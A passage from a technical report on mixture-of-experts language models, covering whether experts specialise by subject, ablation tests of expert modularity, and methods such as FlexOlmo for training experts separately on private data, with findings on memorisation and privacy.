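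The team estimated that on 512 processors, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one. They then calculated that the best model 32 processors could train in five days would have an intermediate sparsity, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design. This means it would give the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. These figures are predictions, but the team also trained models of up to 250 billion parameters and reports that their ranking changed as expected when the budget was set in hardware time instead of arithmetic. The best sparsity will differ between clusters, so these results are weak evidence about whether Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each with 96 to 97% of its parameters inactive, is too sparse.

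*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the expert layers should get a growing share of the computation relative to attention as the budget increases, though this share grows more slowly in sparser models. A slightly wrong split seems to do little harm. In the Ant Group experiments, giving attention anywhere from 20% to 50% of the arithmetic made little difference.

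On a device with little memory, a model can save space by running the same layers more than once. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares such designs at a fixed training budget. With 3 gigabytes for the parameters, the predicted best model has one billion active parameters and eight experts per layer, and passes each token through its layers twice. With 10 gigabytes, it has 1.6 billion active parameters and 16 experts per layer, and runs each layer once. Sparsity is worthwhile in both cases, but the tighter memory limit favors fewer experts.

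## Do experts divide the work by subject?

Experts in ordinary MoE models usually specialise in something much narrower than a subject such as law or medicine. Switching off the experts that a model uses most for one subject often damages its other abilities too. Developers can get experts that divide more cleanly by subject if they train the model for it.

Two claims about how experts specialize are easy to confuse. The first is that the router sends tokens from one kind of text to certain experts more often than to others. The second is that ablating those experts harms one ability and spares the rest. A developer who wants to delete a capability depends on the second claim, which routing counts cannot establish. An expert that receives most of the medical tokens might add little to the output, do a job that other experts could also do, or do something that legal text needs just as much.

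### Which tokens go where

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, trained a sparse model on several languages and examined which tokens each expert received. They found no experts that specialised by language, as English, Japanese, French and Chinese tokens went to the same experts. Some experts specialised in numbers, some in proper names, and some in conjunctions and articles.

Later reports disagree with one another. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and of OLMoE, a small open model, saw different domains use different experts, while Mixtral's developers saw little of this. They trace such differences to the simplicity of the router, which only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix $W$. For two tokens $x$ and $x'$,

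$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. (The paper proves a tighter bound, which concentrates on the directions in which token vectors vary most.) Medical and legal tokens have different vectors on average, so on average they use different experts, even if nothing in the router corresponds to medicine or law. The inequality works in one direction only. Tokens with very different vectors can still end up at the same experts.

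The pattern is hard to interpret at a finer scale. The same study ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 contest mathematics questions. For each solution, it listed the experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two models' solutions to the same question shared only about 60% of those experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to different questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts in its later layers to read a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began to write an answer, so looking at prompts alone can give a misleading picture of which experts a model uses.

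Differences in load balancing probably explain some of the disagreement between reports. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models that balanced the load either within each micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one processor handles at a time, or across the whole batch. Domain preferences were clearer with whole-batch balancing than with micro-batch balancing, which produced hardly any specialisation by domain for the same reason that balancing within single sequences works against it.

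### Narrow specialists or mixed bags

Experts' specialties look clearer when researchers drop broad subject labels. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, collected the 20 texts on which each expert changed its layer's output most and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX typesetting code, another completes rules from role-playing games, and a third responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks.

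They also tested whether these experts influence the output. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences that should activate the expert and lead it to promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but nobody switched the experts off to see how the model would change. The descriptions may also miss an expert's more routine work, because they are based on the 20 texts that activate it most strongly.

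Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reached a similar view by another route. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. Many such features have a recognisable meaning, such as a type of code or a place name. An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one term per selected expert:

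$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j \in T} g_j \, w_i \cdot E_j(x)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the autoencoder's learned weights and bias for the feature. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied, on average, 51% of the experts' positive contributions, although the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. The model has no single code expert or mathematics expert to remove. In that layer, one expert mostly handles Java and Android code, and another handles front-end web code. Geometry has a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials.

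In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the features from all the experts by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled a single coherent subject, its features would all fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 under random assignment. Most experts therefore cover many unrelated small topics, with only a little more coherence than chance.

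Text contains far more small topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues argue that topics which rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, because the expert seldom has to handle both at once. Java would then share an expert more easily with weather reports than with Python. An expert could therefore look like a specialist on the texts it responds to most strongly and still handle a mixture of topics overall.

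Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a clearer division inside the experts. They studied neurons, the individual numbers that an expert computes between its input and output matrices. Their score for a neuron combines the routing weight $g$ of its expert, its activation $a$, and the length of the vector $w$ that it adds to the output:

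$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t} (g_t\, a_t)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of a text sample. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer across six models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Neurons that mattered for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts: 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of them. But those experts also contained neurons for other domains. This explains how routing can lean toward a subject without any expert belonging to it, and why deleting a whole expert is a blunt way to delete a subject.

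Task format also mattered. Within the same subject or language, multiple-choice questions and ordinary generated text shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. The experts that researchers identify from exam questions may therefore not be the ones the model relies on when it writes an essay.

### What happens when experts go missing

Developers who shrink MoE models often rank experts by routing statistics, such as how often the router picks them, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, checked whether such statistics predict what an expert contributes. At each of 200 token positions, they ablated the active expert ranked highest on a statistic and measured how much the model's loss rose. They then restored that expert, did the same for the lowest-ranked active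 expert, and compared the two increases.

The audit made 60 such comparisons, covering four statistics at five layers of three models. None showed a reliable effect after correction for the number of tests, apparently because the experts in most layers are highly redundant. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of a token's eight active experts from one layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), which lowered the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats and lowered that probability by about 35%. With 200 positions per comparison, the audit could have missed small effects. It also removed experts at single positions, whereas actual pruning removes them everywhere and is usually followed by fine-tuning.

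A single expert can still strongly affect a model's output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave a model the opening "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and ablated one expert. The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert affected the prediction, but one prompt can't show whether removing it would leave predictions on other subjects unchanged.

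A model can still perform a task after losing most of its experts. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed half of all experts with negligible harm to translation and 70% with minor losses. The remaining experts are sufficient for translation, but they may also do other things, and the deleted experts may have been able to translate too. The result is therefore useful for building a small translation model, but it doesn't show that removing the remaining experts instead would leave a model unable to translate.

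### A strict test on Command A+

To show that a group of experts is a module for some ability, researchers need to choose the group and name the ability before they see what removing the group does. Otherwise they can search through many groups until one appears to fit. They also need to remove random groups of the same size for comparison, because removing any 16 experts does some damage. They should measure the harm to other abilities too, and check that the result holds on new text and under more than one measure of performance.

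Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, applied these standards to Command A+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere. It has 218 billion total parameters and 25 billion active ones, with 128 routed experts, of which eight run on each token, and one shared expert. The test went as follows:

1. The researchers ran labelled text through the model and recorded which experts it used.
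2. For each of six kinds of text, they defined a family of the 16 experts most characteristic of it. The families were for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.
3. They fixed the six families and their expected roles before ablating anything.
4. They ablated one family at a time by making its experts impossible for the router to select. Other experts took over their places.
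5. They measured the damage to the family's own ability and to the others, and repeated the process with about ten random sets of 16 experts.

Let $\Delta_F(A)$ be the damage to ability $A$ from ablating family $F$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the damage from random sets. A family counts as a module for $A$ if

$$\Delta_F(A) > \mu + 2\sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{B \neq A} \Delta_F(B) \le \tfrac{1}{3}\, \Delta_F(A)$$

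Under the one-third limit, the worst damage elsewhere can be at most a third of the damage to the family's own ability. A stricter version accounts for sampling error by comparing the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for damage elsewhere with a third of the lower end of the interval for damage to the family's own ability.

The researchers scored the ablations with four metrics: accuracy on test questions, and the probabilities the model gives to the text of a problem, to a correct solution, and to ordinary text in each language. For the languages, they used a standard set of translated passages and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main results are below, in nats of added loss.

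| Family | Damage to its own ability | Random-set threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, barely | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, barely | Fail |
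| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed the strict test. A rise of 1.80 nats means that the model gave correct Arabic tokens about a sixth of their former probability, as a geometric average. The interval runs from 1.73 to 1.86. Even at the low end, the limit for damage elsewhere would be 0.58, well above the 0.43 for English. The off-target figures in the table compare languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities, so Arabic's pass shows that the ablation largely spared other languages but is weaker evidence that it spared mathematics or code.

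Mathematics failed because the result depended on the metric. Ablating its family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems, but also by 11 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions instead, the damage looked more selective, though not by enough to pass the strict rule. They suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share some mechanisms, which the model uses when it has to work through a problem but barely uses when it only scores a short answer that the researchers supply.

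The code family had the opposite pattern. Ablating it did not change accuracy on programming problems, but raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics text by 0.62. These experts process mathematics as well as code. It is uncertain whether the model needs them to write working programs, because 60 problems are too few to detect a small drop in accuracy.

The Spanish family of experts looked selective on the translated passages, but on Wikipedia text, ablating it also damaged performance on Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share only two experts, and the study did not establish whether those two caused the damage to Arabic. Salomone and colleagues suggest that routing can separate Arabic because its script and vocabulary are distinctive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has a distinctive script and its family clearly failed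 the test.

The researchers repeated the ablations on a 16-bit version of the model to check that 4-bit compression had not caused the result. Again, only Arabic passed, with damage of 1.81 nats. They also applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B and found the same separation between language experts and task experts that Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had reported for that model in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*. In Qwen3, the expert sets for two languages had an overlap of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Qwen3 may therefore be more modular than Command A+, although this comparison covers only routing, not the effects of removing experts.

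The accuracy results rest on small samples. The mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four more wrong answers. The broader test had 80 questions, and the researchers ran each accuracy test once. The random threshold is also rough, because it comes from about ten draws. The paper identifies experts by number alone, which suggests that a family consists of the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so families chosen layer by layer might separate more cleanly. The study covered a single model, so it cannot show how common modules are in MoE models generally. It also did not test a family for safety behaviour, such as the experts that other researchers have linked to refusal.

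### Forcing tokens onto a path

A token passes through experts in every layer, and the sequence of experts may be more informative than any single one. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the top-ranked expert for each token at successive layers and called this sequence the token's path. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so a path can be far more specific than an expert. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that shared a path through the middle layers tended to share a function, even across languages. For example, the English word "overseas" took the same path as Chinese words with that meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed one path in Python code, another when it introduced a statement, and a third in clock times.

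This work also suggests which layers might hold a language module. Across six models, routers used little information about language in the middle layers and more in the first and last layers. Bandarkar and colleagues likewise found language specialists mainly in early and late layers. The Arabic result fits this pattern, because the Command A+ test ablated experts at every layer.

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) of the chip company AMD tested whether paths control what a model writes. They built a path for a concept by picking, in each layer, the expert that the concept's typical words used most often. While the model generated text, they added a fixed bonus to the router's score for each expert on that path. The router chose the remaining seven experts as usual. For comparison, they used the same bonus to force tokens onto random paths.

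Forcing the model onto a path for a particular format greatly changed the text it produced. The researchers took Python code in which a colon normally comes before a data type and forced the model onto the path for clock times. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of its output, compared with 2% on a random path. Many of the digit strings were not valid times.

Paths for a topic had much less influence. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to neutral English prompts. It made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, so the path carries some meaning that does not depend on the language. But those words had a combined probability of only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. A path for money also raised the probability of money words without making them more common in the output. Of the nine concepts, religion and money showed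 a strong effect, law a weak one, and the other six no reliable effect.

The authors' explanation is that a format reinforces itself, since each digit the model writes makes further digits more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits. A religious word seems to raise the chance of another by less, so the model drifts back to its original topic. The authors tested this explanation directly for digits, but it remains a hypothesis for topics.

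The intervention was also unnaturally strong, because the bonus raised the top expert's routing weight from its normal level of about 0.42 to about 0.96. At a more natural weight, the religion experts still tripled the probability of religious words on the main word list, but the result on a second list was not statistically reliable. Steering toward religion had a weak effect in OLMoE and none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When the researchers instead removed one expert that the model had selected without the bonus, they found no reliable drop in the related words, which agrees with the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues found. Forcing a path shows that it can influence the output, but not that the model depends on it in normal use.

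### EMO: training for a division by subject

All the models so far learned to divide the work as a by-product of predicting text. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) made modularity part of the training. Earlier designs assigned experts to domains by labelling the data, but labels are expensive and fix the domains in advance. EMO instead relies on the fact that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, and picks each token's experts from a pool shared by the whole document.

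Suppose a document has $N$ tokens, and the router gives token $t$ a vector of probabilities $p_t$ over the routed experts. EMO averages these vectors and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool $D$ to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and selects the top $k$ for each token as usual:

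$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in D$$

Suppose a document has two tokens, and the model has four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token ($k = 1$). The first token's probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second's are 0.10, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.40. The averages are 0.30, 0.325, 0.15 and 0.225, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would have gone to expert 4, but it goes to expert 2 instead, which learns from it. Over many documents, experts that process the same kinds of text learn to work together.

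For each document, training draws the pool size $d$ at random from the range between the number of active experts and the total number of routed experts. In a smaller trial, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 did well with 32 experts but worse with all of them, when it scored 33.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 38.1 with all its experts. With 32 experts, the two models scored about the same.

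EMO also needs to balance its load over many documents. If a document spreads its tokens evenly over 32 of 127 experts, and the router's probabilities match, the usual balancing loss for that document is 127/32, or about 4, compared with an ideal of 1. Calculating the loss one document at a time would therefore penalize the router for keeping a document to its pool. Across many documents with different pools, the total load can be even while each document uses only its own pool. In the EMO experiments, balancing within micro-batches made training unstable, and balancing across processors fixed this.

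The main EMO model has 14 billion total parameters and one billion active, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The team trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. For each subject, they ran example questions through the model (40% of those available for MMLU), kept the experts with the highest average routing probability, and tested the reduced model on the remaining questions. In a separate check, as few as five examples were enough to choose a good set of experts.

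With 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, and with 12.5% it lost about 3. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points. On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts, 41.4 with 32 and 39.9 with 16. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives a score of 25, so a model that starts at 42 and loses 15 points would score barely above chance.

The two models' experts also grouped tokens differently. *EMO* (2026), an announcement by Ai2, which co-developed the model, gives the example of a health article. Nearly all the article's tokens fall into a cluster for health and medicine in EMO, while in the ordinary model the largest share falls into a cluster for possessives and definite articles, along with words like "the" and "your" from texts on any subject.

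Modularity slightly reduced the full model's performance. EMO scored higher than the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) but lower on the other four sets of tests. It was 0.8 points lower on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, 1.8 lower on five tests that require written answers, and 0.8 lower on a harder version of MMLU. On school mathematics problems it scored 12.0 against 13.9. The paper describes the two models as matching, which is fair for most of these gaps, but EMO's mathematics score is about a seventh lower.

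The average results for small subsets leave out MMLU's "other" category, which covers miscellaneous subjects. In an earlier round of training, EMO's subsets did worse on that category than models of the same size that the team trained from scratch. One would expect this if the experts had specialised, since no small group of them would cover such varied subjects. It also means that subsets suit narrow uses better than general ones.

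EMO's tests keep the experts for a subject and discard the rest. The Command A+ test instead removed the subject's experts, and EMO's scores don't measure what that would do to EMO. The remaining experts might still handle the subject fairly well. The shared expert and attention layers stay in every subset, so they may also hold some knowledge of every subject. EMO is therefore strong evidence that training can make a small group of experts sufficient for a subject, but weaker evidence that removing the group would remove the model's knowledge of that subject.

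A separate comparison in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* supports the claim that EMO's experts work well in small groups. The paper converted a model trained with document pools and a matched ordinary MoE into dense models, keeping seven routed experts and the shared expert from each. The dense model from the document-pool version scored 3.61 points higher on average.

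Developers may be able to get some of this benefit without training a model from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min started with the ordinary model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and applied the pool rule while training it on 50 billion more. With 16 experts, it scored 35.4 on MMLU, compared with 39.9 for the model that had used pools throughout. With all its experts, it scored 42.3, so the late change did little harm to the full model.

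## How can parts be trained apart and joined afterwards?

EMO's experts are trained in a single run on one collection of text. Hospitals, publishers and public agencies often cannot add their documents to such a collection because the law or a contract forbids it. They can still contribute to a shared model if each trains a part on its own computers and hands over only the weights. This works best when all the contributors start from the same trained model and leave most of it frozen. A contributor can later withdraw its part, and under certain conditions nothing learned from its data remains. While the part is in use, however, other people may be able to recover some of the text it was trained on.

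### Why separately trained networks do not fit together

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons can compute $|x|$ by adding ReLU($x$) from the first neuron to ReLU($-x$) from the second, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order also computes $|x|$. Averaging the two sets of weights makes each neuron's input weight $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

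*Model Merging* (2026) describes such reorderings, or permutations, of neurons as a primary obstacle to averaging independently trained models. Researchers can search for an ordering that lines two networks up, and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recounts experiments in which merging worked after such a search. A common starting point makes the search unnecessary. The usual test is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other,

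$$\theta(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and check that the loss stays low all the way. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), earlier work found that two models branched from the same partly trained model almost always pass.

Models trained apart need to start from a shared, already trained model if they are to be averaged afterwards. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) gave several language models the same random initial weights and trained each on a different kind of text. The individual models had perplexities below 20, but their average had a perplexity in the thousands. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Averaging worked when the models first shared a period of ordinary training, and worked best when that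 period took about 60 to 70% of the total.

Placing feed-forward networks side by side as experts avoids averaging them, but each expert still takes as input the vectors that other layers produce. If every contributor also retrains the attention layers, those vectors change, and an expert may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. The router depends on the same vectors. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) found that, when tokens went to different experts after merging, altered token vectors alone accounted for between 78% and 97% of the changes, and altered router weights alone for at most 1.8%.

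Such changes are not always harmful, since different experts can produce similar outputs. But in tests with mathematics and code models, *When Model Merging Breaks Routing* (2026) found that merging the routers lowered performance, and that restoring a source model's own router recovered much of the loss. Freezing the attention layers removes one large cause of drift, but it guarantees identical inputs only at the first MoE layer, because the inputs to later layers also depend on the outputs of experts in earlier layers.

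### From shared layers to separate models and back

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues gave each layer one expert for each of eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. A label on each training document determined which expert it trained, so the model had no router to train. They trained the attention layers on all eight sources together, so they still needed all the text at once.

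For unlabelled text, the model estimates the source from how well each expert has predicted the words so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of source $j$ is

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}{\sum_i p(x \mid i)\,p(i)}$$

Suppose a text has only two plausible sources, medical and news, and both are equally likely beforehand. If the medical expert gave the text four times the probability that the news expert did, the medical expert gets a weight of 0.8 and the news expert gets 0.2.

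DEMix also let developers add experts separately. To add one, they copied the expert closest to a new source and trained the copy for up to an hour on eight processors, with the rest of the model frozen. Adding eight experts to the largest model this way cut its perplexity on eight new sources from 17.0 to 12.5, while its perplexity on the original sources stayed at 13.4.

Branch-Train-Merge dropped the shared layers. Li and colleagues trained one seed model, copied it, and trained each copy on one source, without communication between the copies. The system combines the predictions of these specialist models using the same Bayesian weights. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, the set reached a perplexity of 13.0 on the eight sources, compared with 13.7 for DEMix and 14.2 for a dense model trained with the same budget. When Li and colleagues divided the same text among the models at random,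 perplexity was 17.4, so the gain came from specialisation and not just from having more models.

Running several complete models for each token takes a lot of compute. Averaging them into one model takes less, but how much weight each model should get depends on the text. Weighting the models by relevance gave a score of 13.4 (lower is better), while weighting them equally gave 18.0, which was worse than the dense model.

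*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the specialist models into a single MoE model. It uses their feed-forward networks as experts, averages their other layers, and fine-tunes the joined model so that a router can learn to choose among the experts. The model then runs only a few experts per token. But the fine-tuning uses text from all the contributors, so they have to pool data that they could keep separate while training the specialists.

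### FlexOlmo: training beside a frozen expert

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, in *FlexOlmo* (2025), found a way to join the parts without pooling the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) led the work, which goes as follows:

1. The developers train a dense model on public text. Everyone who wants to contribute gets a copy.
2. Each data owner builds an MoE model with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward networks. One is the anchor expert, which stays frozen along with the attention layers. The owner trains the other on its private data.
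3. The owner also trains one row of the router, a vector that determines how strongly a token activates the new expert.
4. The developers put all the experts beside the public one and stack the rows into a complete router.

Every owner trains a new expert alongside the same anchor expert, so each new expert learns to work with the anchor and, indirectly, with the other new experts. The method suits pretraining, but *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that applying it directly in post-training made the experts much worse.

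The router's rows need a sensible starting point. In the trials, rows with random initial values ended up very similar to one another, which made it hard to route among several experts. FlexOlmo instead starts each row at the average of the owner's document embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent what a text is about:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{d \in S_i} E(d)$$

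Here $S_i$ is a sample of 1,000 documents and $E$ is the embedding model. The owner then fine-tunes $r_i$ while the public expert's row, $r_{\text{pub}}$, stays frozen.

Each new expert has competed only with the public expert, never with those of other owners. FlexOlmo compensates by adding a negative bias $b_i$ to the new expert's score, so that it beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

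If the public expert scores 1.0, a mathematics expert scores 1.2 and the bias is −0.3, the public expert ranks higher.

Owners can also agree to a round of router training. Each owner trains a small classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers use these in place of the private documents to adjust the router.

The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Seven further data sets stood in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. The finished model has eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters. It runs four experts per token and so uses 20 billion parameters, more than half the total; its designers wanted modularity more than efficiency.

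Their most detailed comparison used a version with four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The average below covers eight groups of tests, and the last two columns show two of those groups.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
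| Weighted average of the models' parameters | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, fine-tuned on public text only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| FlexOlmo without training beside the anchor | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router training | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| MoE trained on all the data, equal computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
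| MoE trained on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Without the anchor, the average falls to 38.8, barely above the public model, and most of the mathematical ability disappears. FlexOlmo also beats an ordinary MoE model that had access to all the data and the same computing budget. That model was trained on only half as much text, because training it takes about twice as much compute per token. When trained on the same amount of text, it led FlexOlmo by 3.7 points, which is a fair estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart at this scale.

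With all eight experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the public model. These averages give a 24% gain over the public model, but the paper reports 41%, presumably because it averages the gains differently. The full model still trailed the best specialists in their own fields, scoring 48.5 against 53.1 in mathematics and 17.2 against 21.0 in code.

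The comparisons with other merging methods somewhat favor FlexOlmo. Branch-Train-MiX is designed for fine-tuning on every owner's data, which the test didn't allow. In the eight-expert test, Branch-Train-Merge ran two 7-billion-parameter models at a time, so it used fewer parameters per token than FlexOlmo. No model was trained on all eight data sets for comparison, so the performance lost by training separately might be larger or smaller with more owners.

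### What a shared expert can reveal

An owner that shares weights instead of documents may still reveal some of the text. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics set. They gave each model the opening of each document, sampled ten continuations, and counted the document as recovered if any continuation was nearly identical to the original. The recovery rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo, 1.6% for a dense model trained on the same mathematics data, and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on the set. It was 60% for a model deliberately overfitted to the data, so the test can detect heavy memorisation.

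The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for their data sets, because they say mathematics is the smallest set and they repeated it three times in training. But their data statistics list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and 9.9 billion of Reddit text. Training on 50 billion tokens would repeat the Reddit set about five times, so the Reddit expert may have memorised more. Someone who holds the weights could also run one owner's expert on every token, and the test of the combined model did not cover this case.

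A model may have memorised a text even if attempts to extract it fail. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that extraction finds only memorised text but may not find all of it, and cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A rate of 0.7%, or 70 documents in every 10,000, may be tolerable for a publisher's archive but not for patient records.

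The router can also leak information. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo's router vector reveals the average embedding of an owner's private documents, which could give away their general subject. MetaMoE mixes in the average embedding of public documents, so that nobody can recover the private average without knowing how many private documents were used. The objection is somewhat overstated, since FlexOlmo fine-tunes the vector after initialising it to the private average, but the final vector may still be close to that average.

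For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which each owner can apply to its own training. It limits how much any one record can affect the result. If two data sets differ by one record, the probability of any outcome differs between them by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. The factor is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and nearly 3,000 when $\varepsilon = 8$.

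*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which texts had been used to fine-tune small OLMo models, which are from the same family as FlexOlmo. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. After full fine-tuning, the strongest attack scored 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.80 with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 0.58 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Stronger privacy usually makes a model less accurate. The FlexOlmo team did not train any experts with differential privacy, so the effect on FlexOlmo's performance is unknown.

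### Smaller experts from Denmark

Danish Foundation Models develops open language models for Danish. The project brings together Aarhus University, the University of Southern Denmark, the University of Copenhagen and the Alexandra Institute, according to Center for Humanities Computing's *Danish Dynaword*. The partners hope that institutions unable to share their data can train separate experts, and that users can download only the languages and subjects they need. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that the project adopted FlexOlmo as its starting point, and that Ai2 had no part in the research.

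FlexOlmo's experts are large for this purpose, since each adds 4.3 billion parameters. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replaced most of them with low-rank adapters. They subtracted the public expert's weights $W_0$ from a trained expert's weights $W_i$ and used singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of simple matrices ordered by size. They then kept only the first $r$ of these:

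$$W_i \approx W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

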